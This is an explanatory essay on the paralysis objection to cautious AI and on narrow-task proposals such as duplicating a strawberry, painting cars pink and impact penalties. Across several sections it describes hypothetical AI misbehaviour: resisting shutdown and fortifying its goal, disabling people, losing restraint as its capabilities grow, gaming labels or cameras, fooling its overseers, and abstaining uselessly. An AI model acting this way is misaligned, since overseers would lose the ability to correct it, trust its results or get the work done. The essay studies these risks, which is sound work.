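# Narrow superintelligence as a reply to the paralysis objection

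## The paralysis objection and the narrow-task reply

A narrow superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms people at one bounded kind of task and does nothing else. A pocket calculator is a trivial example, since it beats everyone at arithmetic. Many AI safety researchers would like a very capable AI to hold back wherever it is unclear what people want. But human values are unclear in so many places that such an AI might never act at all. One proposed solution is to build a less trivial narrow superintelligence and give it only small, well-specified jobs. Whether that works depends on which jobs of this kind exist and whether the system will stick to them.

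### Why anyone would want a cautious AI

Part of the case for caution comes from how machines learn concepts. Arbital, a wiki where the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others worked on such problems, gives an example in its entry *Conservative concept boundary*. A category includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. Both "all odd numbers" and "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" fit this evidence, but the second rule includes far fewer numbers that nobody has confirmed as members.

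An AI that has seen five burritos and five other objects, and must now make a sixth burrito, faces the same choice. The simplest rule that separates the two groups probably doesn't exclude poison, unless the other objects included a poisoned burrito. Even then, the AI might learn to avoid botulinum toxin but not ricin. A conservative AI stays close to the burritos it has seen and to the usual ways of making them, so it buys ingredients and cooks. If an exotic method looks better, it flags that step for a person to check.

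A value-conservative AI applies the same policy to values. It abstains or asks whenever an action raises a value question that its designers have not settled. D'Alessandro gives two reasons for this in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. First, designers can usually reverse a safety measure, but nobody can reverse human extinction. Second, confidence that an AI acts on the right values can never exceed confidence that four conditions all hold: the designers chose correct rules, training instilled them, the AI applies them properly to concrete cases, and it approximates them well where it cannot apply them directly. If these conditions were independent and each deserved 90 percent confidence, all four together would deserve about 66 percent.

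### The objection step by step

The paralysis objection grants all this and asks what such an AI would do all day.

1. A value-conservative AI acts only where its designers have settled every value question that the action raises. Elsewhere it abstains or asks.
2. Nearly every useful action changes something people care about, or calls for a judgement about what they care about.
3. Designers can settle only a small share of these questions in advance, because people disagree about them or have never considered them.
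4. So nearly every useful action raises a question that the designers have left open.
5. So the AI will nearly always abstain or ask.
6. An AI that abstains does no work, and an AI that asks at every step hands the work back to the people it was there to help.
7. So a value-conservative AI does almost nothing useful.

Step 2 is easier to believe after considering a simple task. An AI that filters spam has to decide whether a charity's appeal or a message from an estranged relative is a nuisance. A task's value footprint is everything people care about that the task either changes or requires a judgement about. Even filtering spam has a value footprint, and running a hospital's budget has a much larger one.

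Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) observe in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that everything an AI does or leaves undone changes the future in some way. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count this as a high impact, since many other trivial events could have swung such a close vote, so they look instead for changes that someone could predict in advance. That seems right, and it removes the most extravagant support for step 2, because an AI need not stop over effects that nobody could foresee. The spam filter's problem remains, though, because its effect on the charity is foreseeable.

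Step 6 depends on how often the AI has to ask. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), notes that a daily check-in would be a small burden if the AI completed a vast number of tasks between check-ins. If a person had to understand and approve every decision about how the AI allocates its internal resources, work could become very slow. Even with more staff to answer its questions, an AI can raise only the doubts it has. If it is wrong about someone's values and does not know where, its description of the plan may leave out the detail that person would have objected to.

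### A relative in moral philosophy

*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) makes a similar argument about people. It targets non-consequentialist views, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Most such views contain two asymmetries: reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit. Together these explain why most people think you may not drive over one person on a narrow track to save five others from the rising tide.

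MacAskill and Mogensen point out that driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can decide which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. So the trip may lead to the birth of someone who would not otherwise have existed, and then to everything that person and their descendants do. Some of them will cause fatal car crashes, and others will prevent crashes just by existing in someone else's place. Over a long enough future, the deaths caused and the deaths prevented could each run into the thousands or more.

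They compare the trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling earns you one dollar. A result below the average saves a life, and any other result kills someone. On standard non-consequentialist views, you should not roll, because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing someone.

Suppose a harm you do counts *k* times as heavily as a harm you allow, with *k* greater than 1, and a benefit counts once either way. Suppose also that *n* unforeseeable harms and *n* unforeseeable benefits each have probability *p*, whether you go out or stay in your chair. Staying scores −*np* + *np*, which is zero. Going out scores −*knp* + *np*, or −(*k* − 1)*np*. Getting the milk adds a fixed amount to the second score, but the expected loss outweighs it once *n* is large enough, so on these assumptions you should do as little as possible.

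MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it as a reason to revise the asymmetries or accept something else that is hard to believe. They are also not fully confident that the argument requires sitting still, because sitting still can also do harm. For example, if an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you have done more than let her die.

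Other philosophers have proposed less drastic replies. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, reports David O'Brien's suggestion that the special rule against harm should cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. The rule would then not cover a crash next century that results from someone's drive to the supermarket, since the driver neither intends the crash nor uses it as a means. The post adds that most non-consequentialists will want a stronger rule. Unruh (2023), in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*, argues that when an act doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. D'Alessandro thinks this is the correct reply. MacAskill and Mogensen had objected to a similar idea using the philosopher Frances Kamm's case of an ambulance whose software will run over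 a pedestrian whenever that saves more patients on board. Buying the ambulance still seems wrong, even though it might improve everyone's prospects beforehand.

The structure of the problem carries over to AI. In both cases a strict rule makes acting much harder to justify than refraining, and the effects of acting spread so widely that the rule applies to nearly every action. D'Alessandro argues that a ban on any behaviour with a nonzero chance of serious harm would leave an AI unable to act at all. The obvious fix is to let the AI ignore risks below some probability, but a case from MacAskill and Mogensen counts against using a single threshold for everything. Suppose a button's chance of killing one person falls just below the threshold, and we then learn that it would kill a million people with the same probability. The threshold has to be lower when more is at stake. This is awkward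 for a value-conservative AI, since judging the stakes is a large part of what its designers hoped to spare it.

The two cases also differ, and some of the differences help the AI. MacAskill and Mogensen's argument depends on harms that nobody can foresee, while the AI mostly gets stuck on effects it foresees quite well but cannot evaluate. Designers can instruct an AI to disregard unforeseeable effects, whereas a person who believes in a moral constraint can't drop it because it has become inconvenient. The AI can also ask someone, which is not much help to a person wondering what morality requires.

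Moreover, an idle AI is disappointing but does not refute anything. Its designers could decide to live with it, although D'Alessandro expects they would replace a system that ignored their requests. Somebody would also have to specify the instruction to do nothing, and he doubts that a system with strong reasons to do nothing would be harmless. If it cared about minimising the wrongs it would ever commit, and expected people to use it later for something it judged terrible, it might disable those people first.

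The biggest difference is in the proposed solutions. MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future, so that the good an act aims at is as far-reaching as the harm it risks. An AI with that aim would be about as incautious as an AI could be. The usual proposal for AI is instead to give it a narrower task.

### The reply and its two claims

A milder version of the objection is harder to escape. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote in a comment about burritos on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that conservative generalisation "still leaves you at a significant disadvantage relative to a non-conservative agent". He did not predict paralysis, but an AI that stays close to approved examples will pass up good options that a bolder one takes, and people who want results may choose the bolder one. In a neighbouring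 comment, Christiano (2016) doubted that designers needed to build in conservative concepts. He thought a capable learner with a good enough way of evaluating burritos would work out for itself which ones were safe bets. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could count on having such an evaluator.

Proponents of the narrow-task reply concede that a value-conservative AI would be useless as a general manager of human affairs, but argue that it could still do valuable work if people gave it only bounded tasks with a small value footprint. The standard example is duplicating a strawberry and doing nothing else.

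This reply makes two claims, and either could be false even if the other is true. The existence claim is that some useful tasks have a small value footprint. The confinement claim is that people can hold a system capable enough for such a task to that task. There may be plenty of suitable tasks, but every system able to do them may also be able and inclined to do much more. Alternatively, confinement may be easy, but the only tasks with a small enough footprint may be ones that don't require a superintelligence.

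The usual terms for the kinds of system involved come from Bostrom's book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range goals. Readers in the *Superintelligence 15* discussion compared the oracle to a search engine, the genie to an industrial robot, and the sovereign to an automated trading system. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* calls the genie a task-directed AI, which pursues a series of limited goals set by its users and has no open-ended goal of its own.

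In 2016 Yudkowsky gave four reasons why such a system might be safer than a sovereign. First, its users can answer questions before and during the task, provided that the AI notices when something is ambiguous. Second, the task can be completed with limited effort in a limited region of space and time, though this fails if the AI always prefers to put in a little more effort. Third, the AI can be less powerful than a sovereign, since it needs only enough power for the job. Fourth, describing a safe way to do one valuable task may be simpler than describing everything people value. It is hard to specify how to cure cancer without killing the patients, but a complete account of human values would have to cover that and everything else.

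Arbital rates this change as only a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that a genie's users face temptation for as long as it runs, because they have a powerful servant awaiting orders, whereas a sovereign's makers face temptation mainly during its construction.

Christiano, in the comments there, thought this was a bad tradeoff. He argued that a genie needs people in every medium- or long-term decision, and if those people must consult other genies, which need people in turn, the human effort could grow exponentially. He preferred an AI that predicts what its users would say and consults them only occasionally. Yudkowsky replied that he expected "avoid unnecessary effects, and check the large ones with me" to be much easier to teach than a full prediction of what people would count as harm. Neither had a decisive argument. Their disagreement is partly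 empirical, as Christiano said at the time, because it depends on which things are hard to teach machines.

*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* defends relying on obedience in later systems too. It argues that the makers of an AI that follows instructions don't have to specify human values precisely. Whether the instructions also keep the AI within a small task is a separate question.

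### Narrow aim and narrow capability

Confinement can mean having a narrow aim or having a narrow capability. A taxi driver who takes you to the station could also drive to the coast, so the driver has a broad capability but a narrow aim for the length of the trip, because you asked for the station. A tram has a narrow capability because it can only go where the rails lead. On the tram you depend on whoever laid the track, rather than on the driver's intentions as you do in the taxi, but the tram won't take you to your door.

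Bostrom draws a related distinction between motivation selection, which shapes what an AI wants, and capability control, which limits what it can do. The two are easy to confuse in the case of an oracle, which looks narrow because it only produces answers. Yudkowsky argued in an older piece, which *Superintelligence 15* reproduces, that a powerful oracle would still need goals to direct its thinking, plan how to acquire knowledge and improve its code. Restricting its output to text does not remove those abilities. Bostrom thought that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI, and that oracles, genies and sovereigns could more or less imitate one another.

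Evidence that a system behaved well on a narrow task is weaker than evidence that it could not have done anything else. However, a system with only narrow capability may be unable to do the task because it lacks general abilities.

### Four questions for any narrow task

The two claims are too general to settle in the abstract. They are easier to test against a particular proposed task, mainly by asking four questions.

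1. **Can people specify success, and check it?** A task fails here if the AI can satisfy the test without doing the job. One commenter on Arbital recounts a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, about a robot that was learning to put a block into a slot. It learned to hold the block where, to its cameras, the block looked as if it were in the slot, when in fact it was far away. Adding information about the position of the robot's joints fixed the problem. Not every task has a fix so close to hand.

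2. **What value judgements remain?** These include judgements about the method as well as the result. A burrito is a simple thing to ask for, but the cook still has to know that poison is unacceptable. The existence claim needs tasks where few such judgements are left over, or where people can make them beforehand.

3. **How much general ability does the task need?** Arithmetic needs almost none. Curing cancer might need a detailed understanding of biology, of laboratories and of the people who run them. The more general ability a task demands, the less its safety can rest on narrow capability, and the more it has to rest on the system's aims.

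4. **Is the result worth having?** Yudkowsky wanted tasks that were "pivotal", meaning large enough to change humanity's situation. A lower bar is reasonable for many purposes, but there has to be one, because a task can always be made safer by making it more trivial. Christiano's point about disadvantage belongs here too. If a less cautious system delivers the same result sooner and more cheaply, many people will use that system, so the answer depends on the alternatives as well as on the task.

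## Duplicating a strawberry and doing nothing else

The task is to place two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a particular plate and then do nothing else. It comes from Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He described it to the writer Sam Harris in a podcast that MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018).

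The two had just discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Yudkowsky gave a short version of the paralysis objection when he said that a robot with this rule would never get around to following orders, since every order carries some tiny risk to somebody. But he thought that trying to fix the wording of such rules was working on the wrong part of the problem. A request for two matching strawberries raises no deep moral question, and in his view getting a very capable AI to carry it out without destroying the world is already "90% of the work, if not 99%".

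He chose the cellular level so that the task would require the AI to invent new biotechnology but would still be clearly physically possible. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) quotes a different version from another podcast, in which the AI must copy one particular strawberry. The copy has to look the same under an ordinary optical microscope, but not necessarily under a scanning electron microscope. This version is probably harder, because in the first one the AI can choose both strawberries.

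### What each part tests

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, explains the purpose of each part of the task. Copying a strawberry at the cellular level requires a very capable AI. If the AI makes strawberries rather than something else, people have managed to direct it. If it then does nothing, it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct, redirect or shut it down. Soares allows that the AI might instead have an excellent grasp of what people mean by doing nothing.

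Even without malice, an AI could make the strawberries and then fail to stop. Suppose it cares only about the probability that the strawberries end up on the plate, and it puts this at 99.9 percent. Guarding the plate might raise this to 99.99 percent, and preventing anyone from switching it off while it checks its work might add a little more. Yudkowsky's examples are building giant fortresses around the strawberries, preventing a shutdown, and building other superintelligences to help. Each precaution may add less than the one before, but an AI that cares only about this probability has no reason to turn down a small gain.

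Filling the universe with diamonds would be easier in this respect, because the AI would never have to stop. On the forum LessWrong, Eric Zhang uses "diamond-alignment" for getting an AI to pursue the goal people give it, and "strawberry-alignment" for getting it to do so without killing them. The narrow-task reply depends on strawberry-alignment.

### Which thing is the strawberry?

Before an AI can make a strawberry, it has to know what people mean by the word. In *Goal-concept identification* (2016), Yudkowsky describes this as the problem of telling an AI to give Sally a strawberry in a way that rules out plastic and poisonous ones. He sets aside the question of whether the AI mugs someone to get it. He also assumes that people know a strawberry when they see one, provided nobody is trying to fool them.

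The obvious method is to show the AI examples. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016), Yudkowsky imagines one person placing objects on a pedestal in front of the AI's camera while a second person presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. After training, the AI itself has to put a strawberry on the pedestal. Its only test of success is whether the button is pressed, so it might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the second person, or build a small robot that grows legs, runs to the button and presses it.

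The problem is that each label results from a chain of causes. A farm grows a strawberry, someone puts it on the pedestal, someone else sees and recognises it, and a finger presses the button. People intend the label to refer to the strawberry, but the AI's evidence comes from the button press.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the second person gets three of them wrong. The rule "the button goes down when there is a strawberry" fits 997 cases. The rule "the button goes down when something makes that person press it" can fit all 1,000, if the AI understands the person well enough to explain the mistakes. In Yudkowsky's example, a labeller slips on a banana peel and marks a scarf as a strawberry, a label that only the slip can explain. So the rule that fits the data best is the wrong one, and a more capable AI is more likely to find it. An AI that understands only fruit may pass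 every test during development, then learn human psychology later and switch to the second rule.

Nor can the AI settle the matter by experiment. If it presses the button with an empty pedestal, the system records a strawberry.

Yudkowsky discusses several remedies. A conservative AI would stay close to the approved examples and buy the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. That would be enough for Sally, but no supermarket sells two strawberries that match cell for cell, so the full task would require the AI to move away from the examples that made the concept safe. The AI could also ask in words whether people meant strawberries or things that look like strawberries to them. Or its designers could forbid it to explain the labels by referring to the person or the button. It might then build a model of the person into a very elaborate description of the fruit, though limiting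 the description's complexity could help. Yudkowsky thought that machine learning researchers could make progress on the problem, and suggested toy experiments with a labeller who makes regular mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center later studied a related problem. *Finding gliders in the game of life* looks for a way to locate a known pattern inside an AI's model of a simple grid world, as a stand-in for locating "strawberry" inside a model of real physics. A solution would help direct the AI, but an AI that knows exactly what a strawberry is may still build a fortress around it.

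### Would a good AI stop?

More than 150,000 people die every day. One critic on LessWrong argued that an AI that cared about people would not put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing while these deaths continued. To pass this test, an AI would also have to lack any drive to preserve itself. So even an AI with good values might fail, and passing could be harder than achieving the kind of alignment people need.

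This seems right but incomplete. A kind firefighter told to fetch lunch and do nothing else might pass a burning house on the way. Most people would want the firefighter to disobey, and it would be odd to conclude from this that the firefighter has bad values.

The firefighter, though, arguably isn't confined to fetching lunch. A confined AI is supposed to stop even when it sees something better to do, because its makers don't yet trust its judgment about what is better. Soares recommends giving the first very capable systems simple, limited goals that end the period of greatest danger, and leaving the larger questions to a slower process afterwards. In the same discussion, a defender of the strawberry task said that it resembled those limited goals in kind and difficulty. The objection therefore counts much more strongly against using the task to test for good values than against using it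 to test confinement.

### Can training produce a mind that stops?

Other critics doubt that anyone could train such a mind. Pope first objects that nobcould raise a child to value duplicating one strawberry and nothing else. People acquire many values at once, and he sees no guarantee that any process exists for instilling only one. He would also rather not abandon the only process known to produce human values to look for such a process.

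Another critic imagines training an AI until it can breed a puppy. The habits of thought that led it to breed the first puppy will probably become active again and lead it to breed a second. The AI may then notice that it can't breed more puppies if someone turns it off. On this view, it is much easier to build an AI that fills the future with dogs than one that makes a single strawberry and stops.

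Pope suggests a way round this. He observes that a behaviour is easier to train into a model when there are more examples of it. There are almost no examples of anyone duplicating a strawberry, but many of people following instructions, doing research and trying not to disrupt things. So he would train an AI on those broad goals, then break the strawberry problem into many steps of largely automated research under human supervision. He points out that the best AI poetry similarly comes from general-purpose models prompted to write a poem.

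Pope adds that this would not count as strawberry alignment, because the AI would have many other values. But the narrow-task reply only requires the AI to stick to the job, as a taxi driver with many other interests can still take you to the station. He describes an AI that has a narrow aim and many values, which is a more plausible target than one with a single desire.

The AI still has to stop once it has duplicated the strawberry, and Soares expects training to fail to ensure this. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games and simulations to pursue goals that its operators state in English. The AI lets certain characters remove it from a game, and it doesn't strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*. Then its abilities begin to work far outside the settings it trained in, and it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn",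 and he predicts that the AI's restraint won't carry over with its skills. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think well, but nothing comparable steers the AI's goals towards the ones its makers intended. Staying switched on also helps with almost any goal, so an AI that reasons well has a reason to stop accepting shutdown.

Soares relies heavily on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but once people were clever enough to understand this, they didn't make spreading their genes their goal, and they invented condoms. Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from this analogy. Evolution could change how people learn and what they find rewarding, but it couldn't adjust their values directly, and our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness to care about. Training acts directly on an AI's values and thinking,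 and the AI will presumably have some concept of what people want during training.

These important differences make Soares's prediction look too confident. However, Pope's point about examples is also a problem for his own proposal. Developers can collect many examples of people avoiding disruption, but none of those people could have built a fortress around a strawberry overnight.

A commenter under Soares's essay asked what may be the central question, whether an AI must become a determined pursuer of goals before or around the time it becomes a superhuman scientist. Soares treats good thinking and effective pursuit of goals as closely connected. The commenter replied that matter and energy are closely connected too, yet the industrial revolution gave people enormous energy without letting them turn it into piles of matter. If scientific skill comes much earlier than determined pursuit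 of goals, an AI might be able to copy a strawberry before it cares whether anyone turns it off.

### Where "nothing else" ends

The AI can't literally do nothing except make strawberries. It needs atoms, electricity and equipment, and it has to gather some of these before it can do any research. One critic found the whole task confusing for this reason.

One defender proposed filling a room, or a football stadium if necessary, with supplies. The AI may use what is there, but it may not make large changes to the world outside or deliberately steer events there. Another participant suggested giving the AI a resource budget and having it say it can't do the job if the budget is too small. Both suggestions replace "nothing else" with "nothing else that is large or deliberate". This is a more sensible instruction, but someone still has to decide what counts as large. An impact penalty is an attempt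 to make that decision with a formula.

The defender also proposed limiting what the AI thinks about, perhaps to the contents of a particular five cubic feet of space, or to structures smaller than 10 micrometres. The AI would not plan to deceive its operators if it never thought about them, or to make itself smarter if it never thought about itself. People would therefore not have to define every kind of harmful effect in advance.

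But a system that ignores the rest of the world can still damage it. Another commenter pictured an AI building nanotechnology in a one-metre cube and releasing as much waste heat as a nuclear bomb. The defender accepted that this would be frightening if the AI were as intelligent as physics allows, but had in mind one only slightly better than the best human scientists, working at a sealed site in Antarctica or on the Moon while people watched for toxic waste. Accidental waste is easier to catch than a plan, because nobody has designed it to escape notice. The proposal's weak point is that it requires control over an AI's thoughts as well as its outputs, and the defender did not know what research would make that possible.

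A more radical criticism is that the limits may be harder to express than human values. The phrase "what this agent wants" may have a fairly short mathematical definition that would apply to any agent. "Put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is harder to define than it looks, because "undesirable" covers so much. A commenter who made this argument proposed that the AI treat its user as a program that was already running before the AI was switched on, and work out that program's goals. The AI couldn't alter those goals by changing the user afterwards, because it would look only at the past.

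Defenders of limited tasks replied that a short definition is not enough. Developers would have to use data collected while AI is still weak to learn what people want, then apply the result to options nobody has faced. They could not check the answers just by asking people, because a powerful AI can fool people. The defenders also doubted that anyone could finish this work in the few months or years between the first very capable AI and the first disaster. They thought that being 95 percent right about human values could produce worse futures than being 95 percent right about a strawberry. A critic answered that this depends on where the error falls, because a small error everywhere is tolerable but a huge error in 5 percent of situations is not.

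The same critic pointed out that designers need to know something about values even to define a limited impact, since they must decide which changes matter. This is a problem for the narrow-task reply because "nothing else" covers the whole world outside the plate. The strawberries themselves raise almost no questions of value, but an AI that has to avoid every change people would mind needs to know what they mind. Walls, budgets and limits on attention help because they don't depend on that knowledge. They leave people fewer effects to judge, such as how much heat or waste may leave the building.

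### A thousand people and a hundred years

Yudkowsky wanted the task to require an inventive AI, but one LessWrong commenter suspected it would mostly require patience and sketched how people might do it.

1. Find a way to preserve the plate for decades, or perhaps centuries.
2. Obtain strawberry ovules, the parts of the flower that become seeds, that are genetically identical and physically very similar.
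3. Learn to grow them into fruit away from the plant. Researchers have already grown tomato ovaries in laboratory cultures, but strawberries would take much more work.
4. Cut the strawberry's genome down to the minimum, so that the fruit grows in darkness, in microgravity and at a constant temperature, with its cells dividing only when a signal such as light tells them to.
5. Correct the process until it gives the same fruit every time, then grow two and put them on the plate.

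The commenter guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years. On that view, the task is hard because biology contains millions of small details that no single brilliant insight would let people bypass.

Another commenter doubted that the plan would work, because tiny differences between cells grow as the cells divide. The first commenter agreed that the team would have to keep measuring the fruit and correcting the size, shape and orientation of its cells, perhaps with light aimed at precise points. The plan also applies only if the task is to produce two matching strawberries, and not if it is to copy one that someone has already picked.

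Even so, the sketch weakens the claim that the task needs a single, extraordinarily inventive AI. If the work consists of a vast number of ordinary experiments, many less capable systems could share it, and people could check the results as they went. This approach would be slower, and someone who wanted the strawberries sooner would be tempted to use the more inventive AI. A hundred thousand person-years of laboratory work would also have side effects.

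The result would also be hard to check. Each strawberry contains millions of cells, and people would have to slice it up to see the inner ones under an ordinary microscope. They could inspect a sample and trust the rest, or they could rely on the AI's own measurements, but then they would face the same problem as with the button and the plastic strawberry.

The commenters also disagreed about what else the winning technology could do. One suspected that a machine able to copy strawberries cell by cell could copy people without much more difficulty. The plan's author expected many of the lessons to apply only to strawberries, or even only to the particular genome the team had chosen. If the first commenter is right, a narrow capability cannot accomplish this task, because any machine that could copy the strawberry would be far more general.

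### Making coffee instead

A critic who disliked the strawberry task suggested replacing it with the Wozniak test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In this test, a simple robot enters a stranger's home and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. People can easily check whether anything has happened outside the house. The critic argued that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, this task should be just as hard for the robot to do reliably.

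The reply was that a coffee robot needs far less intelligence than a strawberry duplicator. A person understands every step of making coffee, so they could watch the robot take each one, or even steer it by remote control using a camera. Nobody could steer a strawberry duplicator this way, because nobody knows the steps. The hard part of the strawberry problem is restraining an AI that knows how to do things its overseers don't, and a coffee robot might pass the test without anyone having learned how to restrain such an AI.

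The coffee test has one advantage that neither side mentioned. A stranger's kitchen contains more things that people care about than a laboratory bench does. The robot has to leave the post unread, avoid the cat and decide whether it may finish the milk. Making coffee therefore involves more human values, though duplicating a strawberry requires greater capability. A robot that made excellent coffee would be good evidence that machines can learn how to behave in a home, but little evidence about whether people can limit a system with superhuman skill in biology to duplicating one strawberry.

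### Making correction the only goal

The problem would be easy if the AI only had to stop. Max Harms, another alignment researcher, describes an imaginary AI called Sleepy-Bot whose only goal is to switch itself off, with no preference about whether it stays off. Even if it were enormously intelligent, it would probably just switch itself off. Zhang similarly suggests that "shut yourself down immediately", with a ban on creating successors, may be an unusually easy task of the strawberry type, though he is not sure his intuition is justified. But people want an AI that does the work before it stops, and Harms notes that agents like Sleepy-Bot tend to be useless.

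Harms proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Strawberries, human happiness and even good behaviour would not be goals in themselves. The AI would treat itself as a flawed tool and try to help a particular person or group, its principal, find and fix the flaws. If the principal asked for coffee, the AI would confirm that he or she wanted it hot and black, check that the cup wouldn't burn anyone and that nobody would mind its taking the coffee, and then bring the cup. It would prefer plans that people can see, understand and reverse.

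Harms gives two reasons to think that this goal is easier to instil than human values. First, it is simpler, so rough training methods are more likely to get close to it. Second, the principal may be able to correct a near miss. A mostly corrigible AI will let its principal make it more corrigible, because accepting correction is a large part of what corrigibility means, whereas an AI that wants to make paperclips will resist anyone who tries to change that goal.

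He imagines training that starts with small requests, such as collecting an apple in *Minecraft*. Researchers then expose the AI to less familiar situations, look for the first signs of disobedience and train on those examples. They raise its intelligence slowly, and stop or go back when something looks wrong.

This might solve the strawberry problem without a perfect definition of "nothing else". The AI could ask before doing anything drastic, and if it started to build a fortress, someone could tell it to stop. The same policy also answers the worry about the 1.8 deaths per second, since the AI would have no wish of its own to save anyone and would stay idle for as long as its principal gave it nothing to do.

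However, the argument about near misses works only near the target. Harms expects an AI that is only slightly corrigible to try to get rid of that trait to protect its other goals. Developers would therefore have to make the AI mostly corrigible before it became powerful, and then avoid the loss of restraint that Soares predicts. A commenter under Soares's essay was sceptical for another reason, and considered corrigibility an unnatural property that nobody had defined even informally. Harms would say that corrigibility is much simpler than the alternatives. Without a definition or a good experiment, it is hard to tell which of them is right.

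Corrigibility also doesn't keep the task small, because it confines the AI only to what its principal wants. The task is narrow if the principal wants only strawberries, but Harms accepts that if the principal asked for a biological weapon, the AI should check several times that this was no mistake and then build it. He regards misuse as perhaps the greatest weakness of his plan.

### The price of two strawberries

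The strawberry task tests the confinement claim, but it offers almost no support for the existence claim because nobody needs the result. The final step of the hundred-year plan was originally "profit" and was later changed to bankruptcy. Two identical strawberries are worth about as much as two ordinary ones, and slicing them to check that they match makes them worth less.

Defenders of the strawberry task chose it because they expected useful jobs to be hard in the same way. One of them gave the examples of building a tiny factory, better computer hardware or a machine for scanning brains, but conceded that specifying jobs like these seemed to involve more value judgements than telling an AI to think about one small volume of space.

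## Painting every car pink with the fewest side effects

In Arbital's list of open problems, Yudkowsky describes a task in which an AI has to paint every car on Earth pink. This requires no new biology, and the hard part is to *just* paint the cars. The AI shouldn't fill the galaxy with tiny pink cars, paint everything it finds in case some of it counts as a car, or use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper. It shouldn't shoot someone who stands between the sprayer and a car. If it builds microscopic machines to spread the paint, they shouldn't keep copying themselves after the last car is done.

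The order itself has a large value footprint, since most owners presumably like their cars the colour they are. Even if the AI's users have decided to override those preferences, the AI still has to leave the rest of the world alone, as in the strawberry task. It would be very convenient if it could do so without a list of everything that matters.

### The overflowing cauldron

Yudkowsky and Soares both explain the problem with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In Yudkowsky's 2016 Stanford talk, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

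Mickey's own scoring would include more than whether the cauldron is full. Soares's version, in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, subtracts 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million for a death, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny. The broom's score includes none of this. Like the AI that keeps fortifying its strawberries, the broom always has a reason to pour another bucket, because the cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

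Mickey could add the missing entries one at a time, but Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the list has to grow with the AI's power. A weak spam filter needs few prohibitions, but a very powerful one could stop spam by shutting down the internet. Its designers would have to forbid that, then killing, imprisonment, and any loss of happiness or free will. They would have to think of each entry before the AI found the gap.

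The alternative is to discourage change in general. An AI can fill a cauldron and leave the workshop much as it was, and an AI that avoided all large changes would avoid the large bad ones without having to know which they were. This would help if "big" were a simpler idea than "bad". Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that people at least agree more about what is big than about what is bad. Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland had a high impact, although they would have disagreed about whether to do it.

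### A price on change

An impact penalty turns this idea into a formula:

score = task success − λ × impact

Impact is the distance between the world a plan leads to and the world that would follow from the null action, doing nothing. λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein write the same formula as U = u − μR, and they cap the success term so that the AI can't justify an enormous change with an enormous success. If success can't exceed 1, no plan with an impact above 1/λ can beat doing nothing.

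Suppose the AI has three plans, with these invented numbers:

| Plan | Success | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hire human painters | 0.99 | 10 | 0.99 − 10λ |
| Release self-replicating machines | 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0.999999 − 1,000λ |

Hiring painters scores higher than doing nothing if 10λ is less than 0.99, so λ must be below 0.099. It scores higher than using the machines if the penalty for the machines' extra 990 units of impact is greater than their extra 0.009999 of success, so λ must be above about 0.00001. The AI hires painters when λ is between these two values. At λ = 0.01, for example, the painters score 0.89 and the machines score about −9.

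If λ is above 0.099, the AI does nothing, so the paralysis objection applies again. The AI releases the machines if λ is below 0.00001.

That leaves a range whose top is almost 10,000 times its bottom. But the range is only as reliable as the numbers in the table, and nobody knows what a unit of impact is. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing, then reducing it until the AI does something useful. They don't think this is especially safe. A million small reductions might have no effect, and the next one might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. There might also be no safe range. Naiff and Goel add that people could leave the safe range without noticing, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they don't.

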